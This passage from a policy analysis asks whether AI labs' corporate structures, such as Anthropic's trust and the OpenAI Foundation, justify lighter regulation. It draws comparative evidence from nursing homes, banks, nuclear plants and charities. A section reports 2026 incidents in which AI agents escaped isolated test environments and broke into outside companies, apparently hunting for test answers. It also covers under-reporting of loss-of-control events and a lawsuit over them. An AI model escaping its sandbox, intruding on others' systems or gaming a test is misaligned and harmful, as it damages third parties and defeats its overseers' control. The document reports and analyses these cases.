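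Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. Even if the share passed to someone not bound by the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. The balancing duty would remain, but disinterested trustees would no longer choose directors.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce the trust if the trustees failed to do their job, as could groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough. Neither is a public official or has an obvious reason to sue trustees for being too lenient towards the company.

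### Anthropic's safety committee

The board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had chosen both, although in Liddell's case this is inferred by elimination. Neither the founders nor the investors elected them, so the committee is more independent than one made up of executives would be.

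It is a committee of the company's own board, so its members owe the same three-way balancing duty as other directors. They may give safety great weight, but the law does not require them to ignore the cost of a delay.

### A safety structure that already brings relief

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority-independent board and to leave nominations and executive pay to independent directors. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the voting power for electing directors. The LTBT's power over the board puts Anthropic in this category, so the company's main safety feature already exempts it from these requirements.

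Anthropic uses the exemption. According to KSL's report, this allowed the company to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the sister of its chief executive, on the nominating and governance committee. In an ordinary listed company, only independent directors would oversee nominations, because executives should not choose the people who supervise them.

The exemption fits Anthropic imperfectly. The LTBT, which has no financial stake, fills four board seats, so it partly replaces what Nasdaq's rule would have done. But Zinner reports that trustees must notify the nominating and governance committee before they appoint a new trustee. An executive on that committee therefore learns in advance who will join the body meant to check the executives. Notice is far short of a veto, but the exemption applies to a committee whose independence matters.

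The usual reason for exempting controlled companies from independence rules fits even less well. An owner with most of the votes normally has a lot of money at stake and will watch management closely to protect it, so other investors need less help from the rules. The LTBT's trustees have a reason to watch over the mission, but they have no reason to watch over the executives' pay because the trust has no money at stake.

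Eligibility for Nasdaq's exemption depends only on who holds the votes, so the test is easy to apply and check. Meta also qualifies, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of its votes. Nasdaq did not design the exemption to reward safety, and an AI regulator that copied the test would give the same relief to a company controlled by a disinterested trust and a company controlled by one founder.

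### OpenAI's path to its present form

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit.

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its for-profit subsidiary. Only a minority of board members could have a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

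In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business, with the nonprofit as a shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, have authority over charities and their assets. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

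OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. Investors exchanged their profit-capped interests for ordinary, uncapped stock in the new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft held about 27%.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N stock, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. On paper, this is a stronger right than that of Anthropic's LTBT because it covers every seat on the board.

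The Foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI Group, which it controls, because its wealth, and so its capacity to make charitable grants, depends largely on the company's value. Its directors do not personally profit from that interest, but holding back a profitable model would still cost the Foundation money, whereas a similar decision at Anthropic would cost its trustees nothing.

### What the attorneys general obtained

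Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection to OpenAI's recapitalisation, listing the conditions the company had accepted. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that addressed many of the same points.

The most unusual condition is that OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Directors of an ordinary PBC, Anthropic included, are expected to balance the two. An advocate of regulatory relief would want a structure to keep profit out of safety and security decisions, as OpenAI's rule does.

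The rule's reach depends on what counts as a question of safety or security. A model's ability to help someone make a weapon clearly counts. It is less clear whether the rule covers a decision to move up a launch because a rival is about to release something, or to give a safety team less computing power. Directors could describe either as an ordinary business matter and weigh profit as usual.

The wording of the mission also matters more under such a rule. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried, a critic of the structure whom Fortune interviewed, thought the change less significant than it might seem. Directors can hardly ignore safety if their mission is to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity, but the new wording makes it easier for them to argue that a fast release is itself a benefit.

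OpenAI also had to keep its Safety and Security Committee within the Foundation. The committee oversees safety practices across the organisation and can require changes, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It bears more directly on whether a particular model reaches the public than any other feature at either lab. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is a Foundation director who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board but may attend its meetings as an observer.

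OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. In the California memorandum, it agreed to stay in the state and to keep working to reduce the risks its products pose to teenagers and others. A regulator considering lighter rules would value the advance notice most, because it lets officials respond before a company's structure changes.

These terms also give OpenAI a kind of outside enforcer that Anthropic lacks, since the two attorneys general can now check the company's conduct against a written list of promises. But they are generalists with many other duties, and may struggle to tell whether a safety committee's technical judgement is sound.

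### One foundation, nearly the same board twice

The Foundation can remove OpenAI Group's directors, but Fortune reported in June 2026 that nearly every Foundation director also sat on the company's board. If mission and profit conflicted, mostly the same people would make the company's decision and then review it for the Foundation.

Jennings's conditions only partly addressed this problem. They required that, within a year of the recapitalisation, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, not serve on OpenAI Group's board. Those two can ask awkward questions and keep a record, but the other directors can outvote them. Anthropic avoids the problem by keeping its trustees and directors separate, but its trustees know less about the company's daily work as a result.

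One advantage of overlapping boards is that the Foundation does not have to rely on management to pass on bad news. The shared directors attend the company's board meetings, where they learn things that outside trustees may never hear. The mission-only rule also applies to them when they sit on the company's board. However, the arrangement cannot provide a second opinion from people who took no part in the original decision.

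The September 2026 appointment of Paul Christiano brought a specialist in AI alignment into OpenAI's governance. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and later served as one of the LTBT's first trustees, so he has seen both models from within. His expertise could improve OpenAI's decisions a good deal, but it would be a structural feature only if a rule required his successors to have it too.

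### The ordinary companies

Unlike the two hybrids, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are each ultimately controlled by one or two people. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta in the same way. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024.

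| Lab | Purpose and legal form | Who chooses the directors | Limit on profit | Internal safety body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC; directors balance three interests | LTBT four, general vote three | None | Board committee on safety and risk |
| OpenAI | PBC; mission alone governs safety decisions | OpenAI Foundation, all seats | None since 2025 | Foundation committee that can halt a release |
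| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly its founders | None | Councils within management |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Shareholders, mainly Zuckerberg | None | Staff who answer to management |
| xAI | Part of an ordinary corporation | SpaceX's shareholders, mainly Musk | None | Staff who answer to management |

None of these labs now caps profits. OpenAI was the only one that did, and it dropped the cap when it needed more capital than investors would provide on those terms. If a regulator required a profit cap for lighter regulation, none of the labs would currently qualify.

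All five labs are also well protected from outside shareholders. Zuckerberg could delay a Meta model for safety reasons even if every other investor objected, and Anthropic's founders could defeat a shareholder resolution demanding faster releases. But when the people in charge are the ones taking the risk, only Anthropic and OpenAI give someone else a legal right to replace directors for the sake of the mission. The other three labs rely on whoever holds the most votes to show restraint.

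The comparison also complicates the signalling argument, which assumed that a safety structure is harder for careless labs to adopt than for careful ones. Anthropic created its trust while it was a young, independent company. For Google DeepMind to have anything similar, Alphabet would have to give up control of one of its most valuable divisions, however careful DeepMind's leaders are. Regulatory relief for safety structures would therefore favour stand-alone companies over labs inside larger groups, and would partly reward corporate history.

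## Whether corporate structure changes conduct

The case for lighter regulation depends on a safety-oriented structure making a lab safer, or showing that it already is. No one can observe how the same lab would have behaved under different owners, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it is theoretical, and much of the rest comes from industries where researchers could compare hundreds or thousands of organisations. The labs' own record is short, though 2026 added a good deal to it.

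### Trustees under pressure

Weiss gives a worked example of why well-meaning trustees may give in to investors. A startup has one product and depends on one investor, who threatens to withhold further money unless the startup releases the product at once. With more time, the startup could add a safety feature that would raise the product's net value to society by 10. If the trustees refuse, the startup closes and society gets nothing. The table's last column, added to Weiss's example, shows a company that does what the investor wants.

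| Product's value without / with the feature | Trustees free of pressure | Trustees under pressure | Company that obeys the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 / −5 | No release: 0 | No release: 0 | −15 |
| −5 / 5 | Release with feature: 5 | No release: 0 | −5 |
| 5 / 15 | Release with feature: 15 | Release without feature: 5 | 5 |

The investor's threat leaves society worse off by 5 in the second row and by 10 in the third. In the third row, the trustees give in because a product without the feature is still better than no product, so they need not be corrupt or insincere. They also block two harmful releases that an obedient company would have made. Formal control prevents net harm in this example, but it does not secure extra safety work on a product that is already worth releasing. This is a problem for regulatory relief, because many testing duties apply to models that are probably worth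 releasing but could still be safer.

The trustees also have to know which situation they are in. Weiss imagines an AI system that controls nuclear missiles. Anyone can see that losing control of it would be a disaster, but judging how likely that is takes technical knowledge, and the founders will usually have more of it than the trustees. Software that picks songs for a playlist may be simple but have effects on culture that are hard to foresee, so trustees with a background in public policy would be more useful. Trustees who suspect the founders of greed may also err towards caution and block a product that the founders correctly describe as safe.

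Much of this argument concerns young companies. Venture capitalists invest in stages, so a startup that displeases them may not get the next instalment. Anthropic can now sell shares to the public, so it depends less on any one investor, although it still relies on a few suppliers of computing power.

Weiss's criticism of profit caps also rests on an example. Two investors each own half of a company worth $100 million. A proposed safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. An investor without a cap gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. An investor whose payout is capped at $50 million gets either $50 million or $45 million. That investor loses $2.5 million on average and so has a financial reason to oppose the feature.

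The result depends on the safety feature being the gamble. If a rushed release offered the same odds, the capped investor would oppose the release instead, and the cap would make the company more careful. Weiss's other objection is that caps matter little to investors with strategic aims. The evidence for this is a survey of 79 corporate venture arms, only 11% of which put financial returns first.

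Weiss adds that an ordinary corporation, whose directors can already favour safety, can also give an outside body a contractual veto over certain decisions. If so, a regulator that reserved relief for PBCs would deny it to an ordinary corporation whose safety trustees held a real veto. But the law only permits directors to put safety first. Whether they want to depends partly on who appoints them, and Weiss's legal argument does not show that this part of the structure is irrelevant.

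### Companies owned by foundations

Denmark has long had companies controlled by foundations, which have no shareholders. Examples include the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish companies. These findings suggest that a company without profit-seeking owners need not lose direction or fail, and that disinterested control can last for decades in a competitive business.

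The record of foundation-owned companies is weaker evidence about safety. Surviving and borrowing little are signs of financial caution, and a company can be cautious with money while selling a dangerous product. Comparing these companies with others also cannot separate the foundation's effect from the founder's, because founders usually give foundations companies that are already successful, and founders who do so probably care more than most about their company's long-term future. Danish foundations of this kind also answer to a public supervisor, so their record does not show how they would act under less state scrutiny.

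*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021), another Danish study, found that companies performed better financially when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's management. By this measure, Anthropic's separate trustees look better than OpenAI's overlapping boards. Here too, the distance may not have caused the better performance, because a well-run foundation might both keep its distance and choose good managers.

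### Nursing homes

In nursing homes, as in AI labs, outsiders find it hard to judge quality, so an owner can save money by cutting corners that customers won't notice. Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009), in *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003. All the statistically significant differences favoured nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three. The rest had mixed results or found no clear difference.

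The pooled differences were small. Nonprofit homes had 11% more staff or better-trained staff. In staff hours alone, the gap was about 25 minutes per resident per day. Nonprofits had about six fewer cases of pressure ulcers per thousand residents. They also used physical restraints less and had about 10% fewer violations in government inspections, but neither difference was statistically significant. The inspection result is the most relevant to a regulator considering relief, and it would not justify inspecting nonprofit homes less often.

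None of the 82 studies assigned homes to owners at random, so the gap could reflect differences in residents. If sicker people choose nonprofit homes, a simple comparison makes those homes look worse than they are. *Effect of Nursing Home Ownership on the Quality of Post-Acute Care* (Grabowski, Feng and colleagues, 2013) used distance to address this problem. People tend to pick a home nearby, and whether the nearest one is a nonprofit should have little to do with how ill they are. In a national group of American patients admitted in 2004 and 2005, the researchers found that those in nonprofits returned to hospital less often within 30 days and improved more in mobility, pain and daily functioning. Without the correction, the data showed no consistent relationship between ownership and quality, according to Healthcare Economist's *Effect of nursing home ownership on quality* (2013).

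This method removes differences between patients, but not differences between the people who set up and run the homes. A charity founded by people devoted to the elderly might give equally good care under a for-profit charter. Homes that change owners offer a partial test. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) examined such homes. In the United States and Sweden, homes declined on some measures of quality after becoming for-profit. Homes that became nonprofit generally improved, but the improvement began before they converted, so the new legal form cannot fully explain it.

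Studies of private equity firms, which typically buy companies to resell them at a profit, allow comparisons between for-profit owners. Braun, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes*, compared 302 homes that these firms bought with 9,562 other for-profit homes, before and after the purchases. Emergency department visits and avoidable hospital stays rose in the homes that private equity bought. Gupta, Howell and colleagues, in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, estimated that private equity ownership raised patients' mortality by 11%, after correcting for which patients went to which homes. An earlier version of that study, *Does private equity investment in healthcare benefit patients?*, followed the same homes across a change of owner, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between homes. These results are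 among the strongest evidence that owners' incentives affect safety. But both kinds of home are for-profit, so an entry test based only on legal form would not distinguish between them.

The effect of nonprofit status also varies by country. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used official audits of all 10,168 German nursing homes and found lower quality at for-profits in five of six categories. But for-profits charged about 10% less, which may explain part of the gap. In Sweden, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no statistically significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes.

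### Nuclear plants

American nuclear power gives almost the opposite result. After states opened their electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that utilities kept. She found that safety improved after the sales, and that the reactors produced more electricity. Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

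One explanation is that profit and safety coincide. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing, so an owner who sells power at market prices has a strong reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns. A regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers whether or not the plant ran well. Federal inspectors stayed at both groups of plants throughout, so the study doesn't show what profit-seeking owners would do with less supervision.

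A reply, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), questioned the data and methods behind this finding. After corrections, the safety improvement was much smaller and, without 2008 and 2009, no longer statistically significant. The sales may therefore have made little difference to safety, but even the corrected figures showed no sign of the decline policymakers had feared.

Hausman's design comes closer than most to isolating the effect of ownership, because it compares each reactor with its own past. But the sales coincided with the end of price regulation, so the study can't separate their effects. Its relevance to AI depends on whether safety failures cost a lab money as quickly as shutdowns cost a reactor's owner. Embarrassing chatbot errors probably do, but a small chance of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people does not.

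### Banks and governance ratings

Research on banks looks more closely at internal safety bodies. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk managers, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less exposure to extreme losses. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower risk the next.

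The study followed the same banks over time, which controls for stable differences between them. It cannot rule out that a bank's leaders became more cautious, and so both promoted the risk officer and made safer loans. Even then, the score would have been a useful signal, because its pre-crisis value predicted how banks fared in the crisis.

*The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2012) compared the share returns of large banks across many countries from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse than others, and they had not been less risky beforehand. These banks may have differed in other ways, so the study does not isolate the boards' effect. One plausible explanation is that the boards allowed risks that shareholders wanted and that later led to losses. A standard checklist of good governance could therefore mislead a safety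 regulator, because it measures how well a company serves its investors.

Such checklists have been poor even at predicting problems. In *Rating the Ratings* (2010), Daines, Gow and Larcker tested whether governance ratings that four commercial firms sold to investors predicted later events such as corrections to company accounts, shareholder lawsuits and poor financial performance. The ratings predicted them weakly or not at all, far less well than most of the firms had claimed. The study did not try to isolate the effect of governance, but a regulator who uses corporate structure as a signal only needs it to predict conduct. The raters had paying customers who wanted accurate forecasts and data on thousands of companies, whereas an AI regulator would have a handful of labs and few disasters to learn from.

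### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-known test of a safety structure in AI took place at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote. But Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new AI team, almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit, and investors considered writing off their stakes. The board reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him. Three of the four directors who had backed his removal lost their seats.

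Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* argues that the episode showed OpenAI to be a satellite of Microsoft, which had first invested $1 billion in 2019. OpenAI's employees may have mattered as much as Microsoft. The company could barely have operated without them, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave credible. Either way, people with no formal power over the board forced it to reverse its decision and then change its membership.

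Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argued that safety also needs protection below the board. OpenAI had a staff group that reviewed the risks of new models and advised its leaders. But the chief executive appointed the group's members, they had no protection against dismissal, and the board relied on them for information. Caputo proposed that the board approve the appointments, that members be protected from removal, and that their funding not depend on the company's growth. These protections are close to the features that Ellul and Yerramilli measured at banks, which provides some evidence from outside AI that they are associated with lower risk.

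The episode is weaker evidence than it first appears about how a nonprofit would handle a dangerous model. The directors complained about Altman's lack of candour and did not publicly point to a particular unsafe release. Staff who would quit over the loss of a popular chief executive might accept a three-month delay to a product. A board that explained itself better, or had prepared its investors and staff, might also have prevailed. Still, removing the chief executive is the strongest power such a board has, and Altman was reinstated less than a week after OpenAI's board used it.

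### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's structure has not faced a crisis of that kind, but in February 2026 the company removed an important safety commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, had committed Anthropic to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

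The policy was never part of the company's structure. Changing it required the board's approval after consultation with the LTBT, so the trust could object. The trustees may have disliked the change but been unable to stop it, or they may have agreed with it. Disinterested trustees could sincerely conclude that a pause by one lab would achieve nothing, much as the trustees in Weiss's third row release a product without its safety feature. In either case, a regulator that had granted relief because it expected the trust to preserve the pause commitment would have been wrong.

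Critics saw the change as evidence about the whole company. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported the main charge, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they may not agree on what a safe company would do. Anthropic's February argument is its best answer to the complaint about pausing, but it rests on an untested prediction about rivals.

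### Models that broke out of their tests

The incidents of 2026 come closest to a comparison across corporate structures, because similar failures occurred at four labs with different owners. In July, OpenAI agents that should have stayed in an isolated test environment reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that they were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and accessed five customer datasets.

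Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had acted recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its models, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported break-ins by Google's model in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

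OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust did not prevent failures that also occurred at two labs that are ordinary companies. Ranking the four labs by their number of incidents would be a mistake, because the counts are not comparable. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those cases. The other labs' figures come from what they chose to announce, and they count only break-ins to outside systems, a narrower category than loss of control.

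The amount of testing each lab did is also not public. Suppose one lab has 80 incidents in a million test runs and another has 4 in ten thousand. The second lab has fewer incidents but five times the incident rate. A lab that tests more dangerous abilities, or reads its logs more carefully, will also find more problems. If a good structure led a lab to test harder and report more, that lab could look worse than a careless rival.

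Timing also makes the disclosure record harder to interpret. Anthropic published its first cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. By then every lab had a reason to search its logs, and any lab that kept quiet risked having a victim speak first. Anthropic's openness may reflect its structure, its culture or the pressure of that month. To tell these explanations apart, a regulator would need every lab, whatever its structure, to report the same kinds of incident and how much testing it had done.

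### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. He had signed the memorandum of understanding with OpenAI about a year earlier. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, removed protections from them during the tests, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, and that the company withheld details from investigators.

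OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. According to Boone, OpenAI also said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. No court has ruled on the allegations. The break-ins at other labs support OpenAI's point that the problem is common, but they do not show whether OpenAI missed warnings or misled the public, as alleged.

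The two sides' accounts fit Weiss's distinction between problems of conflict and problems of competence. Bonta blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If he is right, directors bound to the mission should have corrected this conflict, and OpenAI's rule that only the mission counts on safety questions did not work. If the company instead failed to foresee what its agents could do, better motives among OpenAI's leaders might have made little difference. In either case, the safety committee's power to halt a release was of limited use because the attack happened during testing. The committee's broader authority over safety practices covered testing, so a court may still hear what it knew.

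Bonta's suit relied on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to companies of any structure, so he could have brought much the same claims against Meta. An advocate of relief could still find some comfort in the fact that a public official acted against a lab within four months of the attack.

### Whether the market overrides structure

Three days after the suit, the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, published a comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) concluded that all three, despite their different structures, favour money when it conflicts with their mission. She attributed this largely to the cost of building AI, which forces the companies to keep raising capital. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2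 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

OpenAI's removal of its profit cap and Anthropic's change to its pause policy both fit this account. The public record probably exaggerates the pattern, though, because the public often hears about objections when a lab releases a model despite them, but may never learn that directors quietly delayed one. A regulator with access to board minutes could check how often such delays happen, but outside researchers cannot.

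The nursing home research suggests another reason the labs might behave alike. Ronald and colleagues noted that some nonprofits in mostly for-profit markets begin to act like their competitors and chase revenue at the expense of quality. Where public and nonprofit homes dominate, care tends to be better across the region, including in for-profit homes. If AI labs respond to their rivals in the same way, one or two labs with unusual structures will struggle to behave differently while competing with ordinary companies. Their conduct may therefore understate what the same structures would achieve if most labs had them.

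## Relief granted for legal form: charities and NHS foundation trusts

Congress first exempted charities from federal income tax in 1894. By 2025 the Internal Revenue Service counted about 1.6 million of them. A charity usually pays no tax on income from its charitable work, and its donors can deduct their gifts. It must write its purpose into its charter and act on that purpose. More than a century of experience shows how well a government can check both the charter and the conduct.

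### What the charter says and what the charity does

Under the organisational test, a charity's founding document must limit it to exempt purposes, such as education or the relief of poverty, and should ensure that its assets go to such a purpose if it closes. TIGTA's *More Information Is Needed to Make Informed Decisions on Streamlined Applications* (2022), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, sets out the operational test. A charity must engage mainly in activities that further its purpose, stay out of election campaigns, do little lobbying, and serve the public rather than private interests.

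Two rules protect that last requirement. The first forbids a charity from passing its earnings to insiders, such as its founders. The second, the bar on private benefit, can apply even when no insider gains, because the IRS traces it to the requirement that a charity operate exclusively for its exempt purpose. A charity might break only the second rule if it let a stranger's business use its land for almost nothing.

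The organisational test is quick to apply. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, estimated in *Recognition As a Tax-Exempt Organization Is Now Virtually Automatic for Most Applicants* that an official needs about an hour to review an application and the founding document and ask for corrections. To apply the operational test, an examiner has to go through a charity's accounts and activities, and a clean result is weak evidence of how the charity will operate the following year.

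The IRS rarely examines exempt organisations' returns. In fiscal year 2025 it examined 889 of their main annual returns. They filed about 1.5 million that year, according to TIGTA's *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026), so the IRS examined roughly one in every 1,700.

Even the 2025 figure was an increase. MinistryWatch, which reports on Christian charities, put the number at 1,020 in 2023 and 666 in 2024. IRS managers attributed the 2025 rise to new staff. *Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Fox Rothschild, linked it to the administration's interest in exempt organisations, including left-leaning ones and those founded by its political adversaries. An AI lab might similarly worry about relief that officials can withdraw at their discretion, since a government could use the threat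 of withdrawal for purposes unrelated to safety.

Most tax-exempt organisations must file a public return every year. The fullest version covers finances, pay and activities. But an organisation that takes in $50,000 or less a year can file an electronic postcard with eight pieces of information, such as its address and the name of an officer. Readers can tell from the postcard that the charity still exists, but they learn almost nothing about what it does.

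An organisation that files no return for three years in a row automatically loses its tax exemption. In 2025 this happened to 56,932 organisations, while the IRS revoked only 44 exemptions after an examination. A computer can detect a missing return, but a person has to investigate whether a charity that files on time is misusing its money.

### The short application form

Until 2014, every charity that applied for recognition used a form that had grown to 26 pages, and attached its founding document. The IRS had a large backlog, so that July it introduced Form 1023-EZ, a three-page form for small organisations. Applicants tick boxes to state that they meet the legal requirements, without sending in their founding documents. By 2021, three-quarters of the applications the IRS closed were on the short form.

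The IRS reviewed a random sample of early applicants more closely, which gives a rare measure of what a lighter entry test lets through. *The IRS Approves Many Applications for Tax-Exempt Status Almost Automatically*, a report by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, reports that the IRS approved 95% of all short-form applications but only 73% of the sampled cases it had decided (301 of 411). Some of the others might still have qualified as charities but had, for example, failed to answer questions or been too large to use the short form.

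The Taxpayer Advocate Service then read the founding documents of charities that the IRS had already approved, using representative samples from 20 states that put such documents online. *Study of the Extent to Which the IRS Continues to Erroneously Approve...* found that 37% failed the organisational test in 2015, 26% in 2016, 42% in 2017 and 46% in 2019. The IRS began asking applicants for a short description of their mission in 2018, but the 2019 sample showed no improvement.

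Some of these failures were probably harmless drafting mistakes, but others were more worrying. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reported that one approved organisation's founding document left its assets to a named individual if it dissolved. In 2022 Brooklyn prosecutors charged a man with setting up 23 fraudulent charities. TIGTA found that the IRS had approved 56 short-form applications from him, all with the same address.

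TIGTA also tested the process by applying on behalf of five fictitious charities. The IRS approved four and questioned the fifth, which the auditors had deliberately given an ineligible mission. An applicant who knew what to write could therefore be approved.

The IRS's defence of the short form is partly convincing. Its managers argued that a dishonest applicant can lie on a long form too, and that a well-drafted document doesn't prove that a charity will behave well. They preferred to concentrate on conduct. A research firm hired by the IRS found no evidence that making short-form applicants use the long form would lower the approval rate. But from 2018 to 2021 the IRS completed only 1,328 examinations under its programme for checking short-form charities, equal to 0.6% of the applications it approved in those years.

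An AI regulator would receive far fewer applications. It could spend weeks on each frontier developer's charter, so it would have little excuse for accepting a lab's word about its own structure. The operational test would be harder to apply, and for that a few thousand large hospitals are a better guide than a million small charities.

### Nonprofit hospitals

Nearly half of American hospitals are private nonprofits. Since 1969 the IRS has required those that want a tax exemption to show that they benefit their community. Before that, it expected them to treat poor patients free or at a discount, but it dropped this requirement after Congress created Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer people.

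The 1969 ruling lists six factors that can demonstrate community benefit but sets no minimum for any of them. TIGTA's *Vague and Outdated Guidance Creates Challenges for Tax-Exempt Hospital Oversight* (2025) found that some of these factors had lost their value as evidence. For example, taxed hospitals now commonly accept Medicare patients and run emergency rooms open to everyone. In Spence's terms, nearly every hospital now meets the requirement, so meeting it no longer distinguishes tax-exempt hospitals from taxed ones.

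Estimates of what the public gets for the exemption vary widely. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonprofit Hospitals, Tax Benefits, and Charity Care* (2026) and KFF's *The Estimated Value of Tax Exemption for Nonprofit Hospitals* report that the exemption is worth far more than the charity care hospitals provide. The industry replies, in the American Hospital Association's *Nonprofit Hospitals’ Value to Communities 11 Times Their Federal Tax Exemption* (2025), that hospitals also train doctors, do research and treat Medicaid patients at a loss. The association's headline ratio counts only federal taxes. The Wisconsin Hospital Association's *Nonprofit Hospitals Deliver Over 11 Times the Value in Community Benefits* (2025) gives the same study's total with state and local taxes included.

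| Source and year of data | Value of tax relief | What hospitals provided |
|---|---|---|
| KFF, 2020 | $28 billion | $16 billion in charity care |
| Congressional Research Service, 2021 | $37.4 billion | $15.7 billion in charity care; $94 billion in all benefits |
| American Hospital Association, 2022 | $13.2 billion, federal only | $149 billion in all benefits |
| Wisconsin Hospital Association, 2022 | $54.4 billion | $149 billion in all benefits |

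The broadest totals include items that the IRS does not accept. The American Hospital Association's *Estimates of the Value of Federal Tax Exemptions and Community Benefits* shows that the $149 billion includes losses on Medicare patients and some unpaid bills. Medicare losses make up $41 billion of the $94 billion for 2021. Excluding them leaves about $53 billion, which is still more than the tax relief for that year, so the hospitals' reply holds even on this stricter count.

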